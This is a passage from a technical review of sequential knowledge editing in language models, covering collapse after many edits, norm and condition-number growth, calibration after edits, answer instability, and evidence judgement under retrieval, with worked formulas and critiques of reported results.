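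The conclusion that most methods tolerate only dozens of edits is a reasonable warning, but the exact limits vary between studies. Li and colleagues found that 100 ROME edits destroyed Llama 2, while Yang and colleagues found it almost unharmed after 107. Both teams used CounterFact and the same editing software. One unusually harmful edit in Li and colleagues' sequence could explain the difference, though neither paper settles the question. With MEND, Yang and colleagues found that 107 edits ruined Llama 2, while Li and colleagues found its MMLU score unchanged after 1,000. Li and colleagues did not report edit success, so their MEND edits may have had little effect.

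The evidence on model size is also mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage better, but in their tests of the Pythia family, 10 ROME edits left the 1-billion-parameter model at 25.5% on MMLU and the 12-billion-parameter one at 2.6%. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports more damage in larger models, with 300 MEMIT edits hardly affecting GPT-2 XL but bringing the scores of Llama 2 and Llama 3 close to zero. The low success rate of MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL may partly explain that difference. Neither result is a sound basis for predictions about much larger models.

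Li and colleagues' claim that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, decline more slowly is also doubtful. Their ROME scores for Llama 2's chat version are almost identical to the base version's, and 100 MEMIT edits reduced the instruction-tuned Mistral to zero on MMLU while its base version kept 24.6%.

### Why a broken model can look safe

Some safety scores rose as the models broke down. On ToxiGen, a model labels statements as hateful or not. After 100 ROME edits, Llama 2's accuracy on it rose from 42.8% to 49.8%, and Mistral's from 42.5% to 56.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from damage to the model's knowledge.

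Their figures support that explanation. Two scores, 43.33% and 56.67%, recur across the most heavily damaged models and add up to 100%, as one would expect if some models gave every statement the same label and others gave every statement the opposite label. A gain from 43% to 57% could then be just a switch from one constant answer to the other. The unedited Llama 2 scored below chance, so the test measured little even before editing.

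Tests that use free-form replies have a similar weakness. If a test counts harmful replies, a model that returns only empty strings scores as perfectly safe. If it counts refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that", a model that produces gibberish scores as unsafe because its replies contain none of those phrases. An auditor can distinguish collapse from a change in safety behavior by also asking harmless questions and checking that the replies make sense.

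### How small disturbances add up

Simple arithmetic explains how edits that each look harmless can ruin a model together. Take the simplified rank-one update, without ROME's covariance matrix C. Edit i has key kᵢ, and the gap between the value it needs and the value the layer now returns is rᵢ. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta W_i = \frac{r_i k_i^{\top}}{k_i^{\top}k_i}$$

For the edited key, the output moves by exactly rᵢ. For any other key k, it moves by

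$$\Delta W_i\,k = c_i r_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{k_i^{\top}k}{k_i^{\top}k_i}$$

The number cᵢ is the overlap between the two keys. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. With an overlap of 0.1, the edit moves the other fact's output a tenth as far as the edited one's, which may be too little to change any answer. After N edits the total shift is

$$(W_N - W_0)\,k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i r_i$$

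Suppose N is 1,000, every overlap has size 0.1, and every rᵢ has the same length, one "edit-size". If all the shifts point the same way, they add up to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 edit-sizes. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the typical total is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3 edit-sizes. The square root appears because the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, leaving only the 1,000 individual squares.

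Even in the lucky case, a fact that nobody edited has moved three times as far as a deliberate edit would move it. The covariance matrix in ROME and MEMIT reduces the overlaps for typical keys, but the remaining overlaps accumulate in the same way.

Ma, Wang and colleagues give an extreme example of agreement, in which N edits set the same answer to the same question and the total update is N times the first. Under the formula above, repeating an edit would do nothing, because the gap rᵢ is zero the second time. But different edits that share a component do add up like this.

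### Growing matrices and growing noise

Ma, Wang and colleagues measured the accumulation in Llama 2. They summed all the updates made to one matrix and computed the largest singular value of the result, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 127.9 |
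| 200 | 57.6 | 935 | 191.0 |

Between 10 and 100 edits, the MEMIT figure roughly tripled, about what updates with random signs would produce. The MEND figure grew ninefold, close to the tenfold growth that full agreement between updates would produce. Over the next hundred edits, the MEMIT figure jumped from 23 to 935, so those updates must have averaged at least 9 in size, more than the figure for the first ten together. Later edits were therefore much larger than early ones, perhaps because each had to correct a model that earlier edits had already disturbed.

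Ma, Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. They prove that a high condition number raises the upper limit on how far an update can disturb the stored key-value pairs, but they don't establish the size of the actual disturbance by proving this limit. The smallest singular value hardly changed in their experiments, so the increases in the condition number and the largest singular value are the same finding.

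Their remedy, PRUNE, leaves the original matrix unchanged and shrinks any singular value of the summed update that is larger than the original matrix's largest singular value. They tested it on Llama 2, using ROME to edit the definitions of concepts. After 200 edits, the reasoning score was 72.9% with PRUNE and zero without it. PRUNE raised edit success from 10% to 36%, so most of the edits still failed. It also kept general scores near normal after 100 edits with MEMIT, but with MEND it helped only up to about 20 edits.

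Another possible explanation for collapse is growth in the overall size of the matrix. Xu and colleagues measured the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, in Llama 3 8B. The norm and the condition number both rose sharply under ROME and MEMIT. AlphaEdit slowed the rise but did not stop it. A model adds the outputs of its layers together, so a layer whose norm keeps growing can dominate the sum.

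Xu and colleagues therefore replace addition with multiplication. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the original matrix by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. Since RᵀR is the identity,

$$\|RW\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^{\top}R^{\top}RW) = \mathrm{tr}(W^{\top}W) = \|W\|_F^2$$

MOSE edits a layer by rotating its weight matrix, which leaves the matrix's norm and condition number unchanged. It reportedly improves editing performance by 12.08% over existing methods and retains 95.73% of general ability. Changes in the norm or condition number can reveal damage, but stable values don't rule it out. A random rotation would also preserve both quantities, yet the layer would then return the wrong value for almost every key. MOSE avoids this by choosing the rotation that best fits the new facts and a sample of old ones.

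In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an explanation for the loss of edit success that is closer to the overlap sum. They find that questions increasingly activate unrelated edits, and that the activated edits conflict with one another. Their method, DeltaEdit, constrains new updates to be more nearly perpendicular to earlier ones, and improves editing performance by 16.8% over the best earlier method they tested. DeltaEdit limits the size of the overlaps, while PRUNE limits the size of the total.

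### When early edits help later ones

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *More Edits, More Stable* that further edits become easier as edits accumulate, for methods that use what they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, these methods compute a gradient, the direction in which the layer's output should move, then subtract the average of all the gradients so far and divide by their spread. A penalty on large updates limits the size of each change.

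In the earlier sum, the average gradient is the part that all edits share, and it makes their shifts agree. Removing it moves the process from the bad case toward the random one. The average also becomes more accurate as edits accumulate, so early edits can help later ones. When Ma, Chen and colleagues skipped the first half of a sequence, the second half went worse than when they ran the whole sequence.

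They prove that under certain assumptions the updates stay bounded and unrelated updates become nearly perpendicular. One assumption is that the true distribution of gradients changes less and less over time. They support this assumption by showing that their running estimates stabilize, but this is weak evidence, since a running average moves less with each new batch even if the distribution keeps changing. Direct measurements are more convincing. In GPT-J, successive normalized updates were close to perpendicular, and in Llama 3 the size of the updates stayed bounded, while AlphaEdit's updates kept growing.

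Their own editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase and a fuller form of normalization. In Llama 3 8B, its edit success was 81.2% after about 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection based on changes to Wikidata, and 72.4% after 500,000. That many edits is far beyond the range of ROME or MEMIT, but success still declined, so "more stable" describes the individual updates better than the final result. A warm-up on unrelated medical facts worked almost as well as one on similar facts, which suggests that later edits benefit from better running averages rather than from the knowledge added by earlier edits.

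Removing normalization stopped edits to Mistral 7B from taking effect but did not break the model, although Ma, Chen and colleagues say that removing it causes a "dramatic collapse". Edit success fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which was also the unedited model's score, and the other scores matched the unedited model's almost exactly.

The locality scores also need careful interpretation. In Llama 3, StableEdit raised locality from 38.9% before editing to 53.8% after 500,000 edits. If the score measured agreement with the unedited model, it would have started at 100%, so it must measure something else, apparently correct answers. The rise therefore means that many answers to supposedly unrelated questions changed. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, locality rose from 0.3% to 69.2%, probably because editing taught the model the expected answer format. That change may be welcome, but it is still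 a change in behavior outside the edited facts.

Ma, Chen and colleagues tested general ability on five language-understanding tasks after up to 30,000 edits. Models edited with StableEdit stayed close to the unedited model on all five. Those tasks do not cover refusals, honesty or confidence, so the results do not show whether half a million stable updates change any of them.

### AlphaEdit up to 10,000 edits

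AlphaEdit's original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced its main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000 in four models. Edit success on CounterFact went as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

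They also ran general tests after every 1,000 edits. These include BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model does well on XSTest by refusing the dangerous requests and answering the harmless ones. The figures for Llama 3 8B are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
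|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit's protection works only up to around 5,000 edits, and that heavy editing weakens both general ability and refusal behavior. They suggest that the method may run out of free directions in which to write new facts.

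The dip at 5,000 edits is suspicious because four quite different models landed within about one percentage point of each other, near the 50% expected from chance. Two of them then recovered, which is hard to explain if the method had run out of directions. GPT-J's recovery is especially strange. If 97.8% of all 10,000 edits worked at the end, then at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 did, but only about 2,414 of those 5,000 had worked at the halfway point. More than 2,300 failed edits would have had to start working while the method was writing other facts.

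The general tests do not show a matching dip either. At 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B scored the same as the unedited model on XSTest and slightly better on judging grammar, yet its CounterFact answers were apparently random. Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that GPT-J's recovery could be an artifact of the evaluation. A measurement error at 5,000 edits seems more likely than a real collapse and recovery.

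The later decline on MMLU is more credible because it is gradual and scores on several other tests fell too. Its timing may not apply elsewhere, since the number of edits a model can take before it declines seems to depend heavily on which facts are edited. Ma, Chen and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 20,000 edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and measured 86.1% edit success on zsRE but only 6.4% on FEVER.

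The XSTest result is limited evidence about safety. The score stayed between 0.70 and 0.84 up to 5,000 edits, then fell to 0.33 over the next 1,000 and stayed exactly there. If safe and unsafe requests are about equally common, 0.33 is the average F1 of a model that treats every request the same way. The score doesn't show whether Llama 3 was refusing everything, answering everything or producing nonsense. BoolQ fell from 0.61 to 0.15 over the same 1,000 edits, so general breakdown is the simplest explanation. A loss of refusals would be a hidden side effect if general ability held.

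The other three models provide almost no evidence about how editing affects refusals, because they had little refusal behavior to lose. Their XSTest scores started at about 0.4, close to the floor, and later settled at 0.33. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL had never been trained to refuse requests.

Llama 3.2 3B showed a clear hidden failure, which the paper hardly discusses. After 2,000 edits, its edit success was 97.5%, its paraphrase score 90.9% and its locality 66.5%, but its MMLU score had fallen from 0.54 to 0.09 and its BoolQ score from 0.58 to 0.07. These results contradict the paper's statement that none of the models dropped abruptly to near zero. They also show that AlphaEdit can ruin a model well within the range of its original tests while the editing scores still look good. Other editors have also combined perfect edit success with MMLU scores no better than chance.

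AlphaEdit failed in some newer model designs. After 2,000 edits, its success on CounterFact was 99.8% in Qwen2.5 3B but 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 rescales each feed-forward block's output before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit's formula assumes that the output is added without rescaling. In Phi-3 the score was 48.9%, but the test was uninformative there. Even before editing, Phi-3 gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris" as the capital of France when prompted in this format.

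Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits. They traced part of the problem to the AlphaEdit software, which mishandled prompts of different lengths when it processed them together. Running the prompts one at a time with standard software seemed to fix the unedited models' output, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The remaining incoherence could come from the code or from the edits.

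## Confidence on edited facts

An edited model can give the right answer with the wrong probability, which matters when software acts on that probability. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) describes a help system that answers automatically only when the model's confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise sends the question to a human operator. An overconfident model gives customers wrong answers, and an underconfident one sends the operator questions it had answered correctly. Underconfidence also causes errors when software picks each token at random according to its probability, because the software often picks a wrong token when the correct one has a low probability.

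### Three measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To test this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

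These bins have equal widths, so nearly all the answers may fall into one or two of them. The adaptive calibration error, which later papers credit to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), uses R bins with equal numbers of answers instead:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \big|\mathrm{acc}(r)-\mathrm{conf}(r)\big|$$

Neither measure shows the direction of the error. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, therefore removed the absolute value to get a signed miscalibration score:

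$$\mathrm{MCS} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\big)$$

A positive score means overconfidence and a negative score means underconfidence. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, and the other half have confidence 0.4 and accuracy 0.6. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2, \qquad \mathrm{MCS} = 0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0$$

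An auditor needs both the signed score and the calibration error, because this model would look perfectly calibrated on the signed score alone, and the calibration error doesn't show whether it is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) always reports the two together for this reason, although its sign convention is reversed.

The signed score is average confidence minus overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the bins. ECE does depend on them, and Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *V-ECE* that it also tends to overestimate calibration error. They offer a method without bins that splits calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, each of which would be 0.1 in the example.

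ECE can't be smaller than the size of the signed score. When the two are equal, no bin errs in the opposite direction.

### Underconfidence after successful edits

Hasegawa and colleagues tested five base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and a version of each that was further trained on human preferences. They edited facts with ROME, MEND and IKE. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and doesn't change the weights. The facts came from zsRE (1,301 test items) and WikiData-counterfact (837).

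One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. The researchers asked the edited and unedited models about his citizenship, using both the edit's wording and a paraphrase. They counted "Syria" as correct for the edited model and "United States of America" as correct for the unedited one. They calculated confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

With the original wording, ROME raised accuracy on WikiData-counterfact in every model and reduced the calibration error in eight of the ten. Paraphrases are a harder test because the model can't rely on a memorized string of words. Accuracy still rose in every model, but the calibration error got worse in six:

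| Model | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Signed score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18% → 53% | 0.057 → 0.106 | −0.032 → −0.104 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 22% → 40% | 0.107 → 0.066 | +0.104 → +0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% → 67% | 0.076 → 0.143 | +0.076 → −0.143 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0% → 59% | 0.132 → 0.085 | +0.132 → −0.081 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% → 69% | 0.127 → 0.143 | −0.123 → −0.143 |
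| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 21% → 64% | 0.051 → 0.089 | +0.038 → −0.086 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% → 67% | 0.038 → 0.157 | −0.031 → −0.157 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 16% → 65% | 0.044 → 0.126 | −0.016 → −0.126 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% → 38% | 0.052 → 0.049 | −0.015 → −0.021 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 21% → 44% | 0.065 → 0.041 | +0.053 → −0.005 |

The signed score fell in all ten models, though in the base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral the fall was small enough to be sampling error. Equal-count bins gave nearly the same calibration errors.

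Llama 3.2 3B was underconfident on paraphrases even though its average confidence rose from about 9% to 52%, because its accuracy rose further, from 13% to 67%.

MEND is a useful comparison because its edits often failed. On WikiData-counterfact, MEND-edited models gave the new answer to at most 48% of the paraphrases, and the signed score rose in eight of the ten models. On zsRE, they gave the new answer to between 40% and 84% of the paraphrases, and the score fell in all ten. This supports Hasegawa and colleagues' view that the shift toward underconfidence accompanies successful edits. The score also fell in nine of ten models on the WikiData-counterfact paraphrases with IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the shift can occur without changing the weights.

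Part of the shift may be arithmetic, because a model with 0% accuracy can't be underconfident and one with 100% accuracy can't be overconfident. A large rise in accuracy therefore tends to push the signed score down. Both versions of Qwen2.5 scored exactly zero on both datasets before editing, which looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of knowledge, so the large falls in their signed scores are weak evidence. A better control would be unedited facts that the model gets right about as often as the edited ones, but the study has none.

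It is also unclear how confident a model should be in a newly edited fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) addresses this with a partly synthetic setting in which Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities after an edit. The edited models' probabilities consistently differed from these.

Hasegawa and colleagues tested only edited facts and left repeated edits to future work. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) investigates whether an edited model can still judge evidence about unedited facts.

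### Why confidence falls behind, and how preference training hides it

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the shift occurs because editing aims to make the new answer the most probable one. If "Syria" has a probability of 40%, "United States" has 25% and other countries share the rest, a model that always outputs its most probable answer will output "Syria". The edit has then succeeded, and nothing in the method raises the probability further.

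ROME's stopping rule fits this explanation. According to Gu and colleagues, its optimizer normally stops when the loss falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new answer if nothing else contributes to the loss. On the original wording, the edited Llama 3 8B averaged 94% confidence and 99% accuracy. The gap on paraphrases is much larger, perhaps because a paraphrase produces a slightly different key and retrieves only part of the new value. Nobody has tested this, and Hasegawa and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a mathematical explanation.

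An edit can also make the new answer too probable on questions where it is wrong. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), ROME raised the new answer's average probability in GPT-2 XL from 0.5% to 35.4% on questions about other facts about the same subject. So low confidence on paraphrases doesn't mean the edit made the model more cautious in general.

Training on human preferences usually raises a model's confidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models become overconfident after such training, and that further fine-tuning can restore their calibration. One likely reason for the overconfidence is that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that developers who optimize for those tests therefore end up rewarding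 confident guesses.

The two effects can cancel. On paraphrases, ROME lowered the signed score by 0.072 in the base Llama 2 and by 0.074 in its chat version. The base model was already slightly underconfident, so its calibration got worse. The chat model was overconfident, so its calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.066. An auditor who checked only whether the error had grown would report an improvement in the chat model and miss a shift about as large as the base model's. The shift would still matter to the help system, because a threshold chosen before the edit would let through a different share of answers.

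### Answers that vary more after an edit

Gu and colleagues studied how much a model's answers vary when someone rewords or repeats a question. They argue that standard scoring misses many failures because it usually checks only the first token. Besides the Klay Thompson edit that damaged an answer about Steph Curry, they give an AlphaEdit example in which the model gets the edited question itself wrong. Asked whether Thompson had ever changed teams, the edited model began with "Yes", as intended, then said he had played his entire career with the Golden State Warriors, yet the edit counted as a complete success.

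Their theory concerns least-squares editing, the family that includes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It starts from the same overlap between keys that lets the disturbances from sequential edits add up. Gu and colleagues go further and argue that a least-squares edit can't both write the new value and preserve the old ones unless the protected keys point along the same line as the edited key. This is too strong. Let u be the part of the edited key k\* that is perpendicular to all the protected keys, and let r be the change the edit needs. Then

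$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k_*}$$

moves the output for k\* by exactly r and leaves the outputs for the protected keys unchanged. This works whenever u is not zero, and AlphaEdit relies on the same idea. The difficulty comes when the protected keys use almost every direction. Then u is very short, the update has to be large, and it can badly disturb inputs outside the protected set.

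Their experiment shows that the two aims conflict in practice. They added a penalty to ROME to protect five unrelated entities in Llama 2. When the penalty's weight was above 0.05, the optimizer failed to converge even in 1,000 steps, though the suggested number is 25.

Their evidence about AlphaEdit is less clear. The matrices they measured fell 10 to 43 dimensions short of full rank, depending on the layer, but in the main text they report fewer than 20 protected dimensions. In the appendix, they interpret these dimensions the opposite way, as the only ones in which AlphaEdit can safely write.

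To detect instability, Gu and colleagues wrote six paraphrases of each question and sampled five answers to each. They then converted every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. With h_i^(j) for the i-th answer to paraphrase j, and h̄^(j) for the average over that paraphrase's answers, they calculate

$$U_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\|h_i^{(j)}-\bar h^{(j)}\big\|, \qquad U_{\text{between}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<l}\big\|\bar h^{(j)}-\bar h^{(l)}\big\|$$

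where M is 6 and K is 5. The first quantity measures how much answers vary when the wording stays the same, and the second measures how much they shift when the wording changes. Total uncertainty U is the average of the two. The reported result is the relative growth, (U after − U before) / U before:

| Model | Method | zsRE | WikiData-recent | WikiData-counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 57% | 12% | 43% |
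| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 44% | 22% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 39% | 17% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 37% | 15% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 44% | 58% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 42% | 55% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 31% | 49% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 57% | 84% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | KN | 42% | 87% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | IKE | 40% | 79% | 16% |
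| Llama 3 8B | MEND | 38% | 56% | 35% |

Uncertainty grew in every case. AlphaEdit did better than ROME and MEMIT in Llama 3 but had no clear advantage in Qwen2.5.

The IKE row is a problem for the paper's explanation. Gu and colleagues list IKE among methods that update the weights, but Hasegawa and colleagues describe it as changing only the prompt. If uncertainty grows by 16% to 79% with the weights unchanged, some of the growth in the other rows may also come from the conflict between a new claim and what the model learned in training, rather than from damage to the weights.

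The numbers are also hard to compare between models. Llama 3 was given different paraphrases from Llama 2 and was told to say "I don't know" when unsure. Some of the paraphrases are odd, such as a question about who made the album *Call the Doctor* that uses the phrase "sonic architect" for the artist. For the two WikiData sets, the Llama 2 questions could be about something other than the edited fact. After an edit to Basil Hamilton's siblings, the test question was which actor played him in a television series.

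To check the measure, two annotators scored answers to 20 edited questions and related questions on a scale from 0 to 5. After editing, the average score fell from 3.75 to 3.32 with AlphaEdit, from 3.77 to 3.08 with MEMIT and from 2.78 to 2.18 with ROME. Uncertainty grew by 35% with AlphaEdit, 43% with MEMIT and 54% with ROME.

Gu and colleagues conclude that damage is worse when uncertainty grows more, but MEMIT's score fell further than ROME's even though its uncertainty grew less. ROME's score before editing was also a point lower than the others, when all three should have been about the same if the methods started from the same model and questions. The check still confirms that quality fell while edit success stayed above 91%.

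A model whose answers vary more may still be well calibrated, because it may also be wrong more often, in which case its lower confidence is appropriate. Gu and colleagues' test can show that an edit made answers less stable, but measuring calibration also requires knowing which answers are right.

### Confidence as edits accumulate

Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, followed confidence over a sequence of edits. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws. Each question had five options, including the old answer and the new one. They recorded the new answer's probability as they added unrelated edits:

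| Method | Before | After 1 edit | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Choosing evenly among the options would give each a probability of 0.20. After 100 edits, the probability was barely above that for three of the four methods. MEMIT's probability went from the highest to the lowest, while AlphaEdit's fell the least.

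In a separate test, the model still chose the new answer in 86% to 93% of cases after 50 sequential edits with these four methods. If the two tests are comparable, the new answer usually won by a narrow margin, and the model was far more accurate than its probabilities implied. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of question.

### Editing toward a chosen probability

An editing method may be able to avoid low confidence by aiming for a particular probability. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) use what they call soft editing, which replaces the single new answer with several answers, each with a target probability based on how often people gave it. They use "calibration" to mean matching the distribution of human answers, whereas above it means being right as often as the confidence implies.

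They tested it on commonsense questions that the models had answered wrongly, and scored how closely the models' answers matched the human answers, from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning toward the most common answer scored 0.48, and fine-tuning toward the share of people who gave each answer scored 0.81. On rephrased questions, the scores were 0.41 and 0.55. Changing the target therefore helped a method that alters the model's weights. It did little for AlphaEdit, whose score rose from 0.32 to 0.38 in Llama 3.1 and fell from 0.42 to 0.40 in Mistral 7B.

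The researchers' own method, SoftEdit, scored 0.95 on the edited questions and 0.72 on rephrased ones in Llama 3.1. It stores a small change to the final layer for each edit and applies it only when a new question is close enough to the edited one. This prevents changes from building up in the model's weights, so SoftEdit's stability over thousands of edits doesn't show that permanent weight changes can preserve calibration. In the same tests, editors that updated the weights deteriorated after a few hundred sequential edits, even when their target was the human shares.

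## Judging evidence after 1,000 edits

Many systems built on a language model search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the prompt, a technique called retrieval. Sometimes a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training, and the answer then depends on which has more influence. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether editing changes the outcome of such conflicts for unedited facts. This is the most direct test so far of harm that leaves benchmark scores unchanged.

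The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as a second case. Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, using MEMIT in batches of 100 and LoRA one edit at a time, at a gentle and an aggressive setting. Anand also applied the same edits to Qwen with AlphaEdit. The test facts shared no subjects with the edits. From 500 candidates, Anand kept the 174 that the unedited Qwen answered correctly and confidently with three prompt templates, so the results concern facts the model knew well.

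### Memory against a passage

Suppose the question is where a company has its headquarters. With no passage in the prompt, the unedited model answers Boston, and the competing answer is Denver. For a question q and a passage c, Anand computes

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

where y_alt is Denver and y_mem is Boston. If the model gives Denver a probability of 0.6 and Boston 0.3, M is log 2, or about 0.7. With the probabilities swapped, it is −0.7. The question, the passage and the two answers stay the same before and after editing, so a change in M can only come from the weights.

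Each fact has four passages:

| Passage | Answer it gives | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's memory | Boston | Keep Boston |
| Genuine update | Denver, presented as a real change | Switch to Denver |
| Plain false claim | Denver, simply stated | Keep Boston |
| False claim with authority | Denver, with an unsupported appeal to authority | Keep Boston |

For the agreeing passage, Anand flips the sign of M so that the resulting score, A, is positive whenever the model favors the passage's answer. The agreeing passage and the plain false claim have the same wording apart from the answer, so comparing them distinguishes a tendency to accept passages from a preference for one particular word. Anand keeps the four conditions separate because an indiscriminate model would accept more genuine updates and more falsehoods, and a single rate would combine the two.

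The three conflicting passages differ only in how they word the same answer, so the model has no other basis for judging which is more credible. Wording may matter less in real documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites one study in which assertive wording made models follow a passage more often in controlled tests, and another in which it was barely correlated with how much models used real documents.

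### Why the average misses the change

In a pilot with the aggressive LoRA setting, the clearer change in scores on plain false claims was the drop in their standard deviation from 12.08 to 5.56. Evidence that the model had come to rely less on passages was mixed. The average score fell by 2.70 and the median by 6.06, which suggest that it had, but the share of cases in which it followed the passage rose.

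A model's average score can stay the same after editing even though the model treats different facts much more alike. If two facts score −10 and +10 before editing and −4 and +4 afterward, the average is zero both times, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 20 to 8.

A smaller spread of scores is harmful if the model's most confident decisions are no longer its most reliable ones, because a system that answers only when confident depends on confidence tracking reliability. The smaller spread does no harm by itself, since halving every score would change neither the decisions nor their order of confidence.

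### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rank n answers from most to least confident and accept only the top k. Coverage is the share accepted, k/n, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over every possible cutoff:

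$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

Here eᵢ is 1 if the i-th most confident answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Take four answers, two of them right:

| Order, most confident first | Risk after 1, 2, 3 and 4 answers | Area |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.21 |
| wrong, right, wrong, right | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the first model would be far more useful to a system that can decline to answer. An image classifier that Geifman and colleagues tested had an error rate of about 29% over all images and 6% over the half it was most confident about.

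Anand uses the absolute value of A as the model's confidence in its decision. The area rises when a model makes more mistakes, so Anand's claim that it changes only when editing reorders the facts by confidence is too strong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, states explicitly that the area reflects both the overall error rate and the quality of the ranking.

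Anand has separate evidence that the ranking got worse. In the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from an already high 21.7% in the unedited model to 34.2% after editing. That increase was about three times the increase in the overall error rate.

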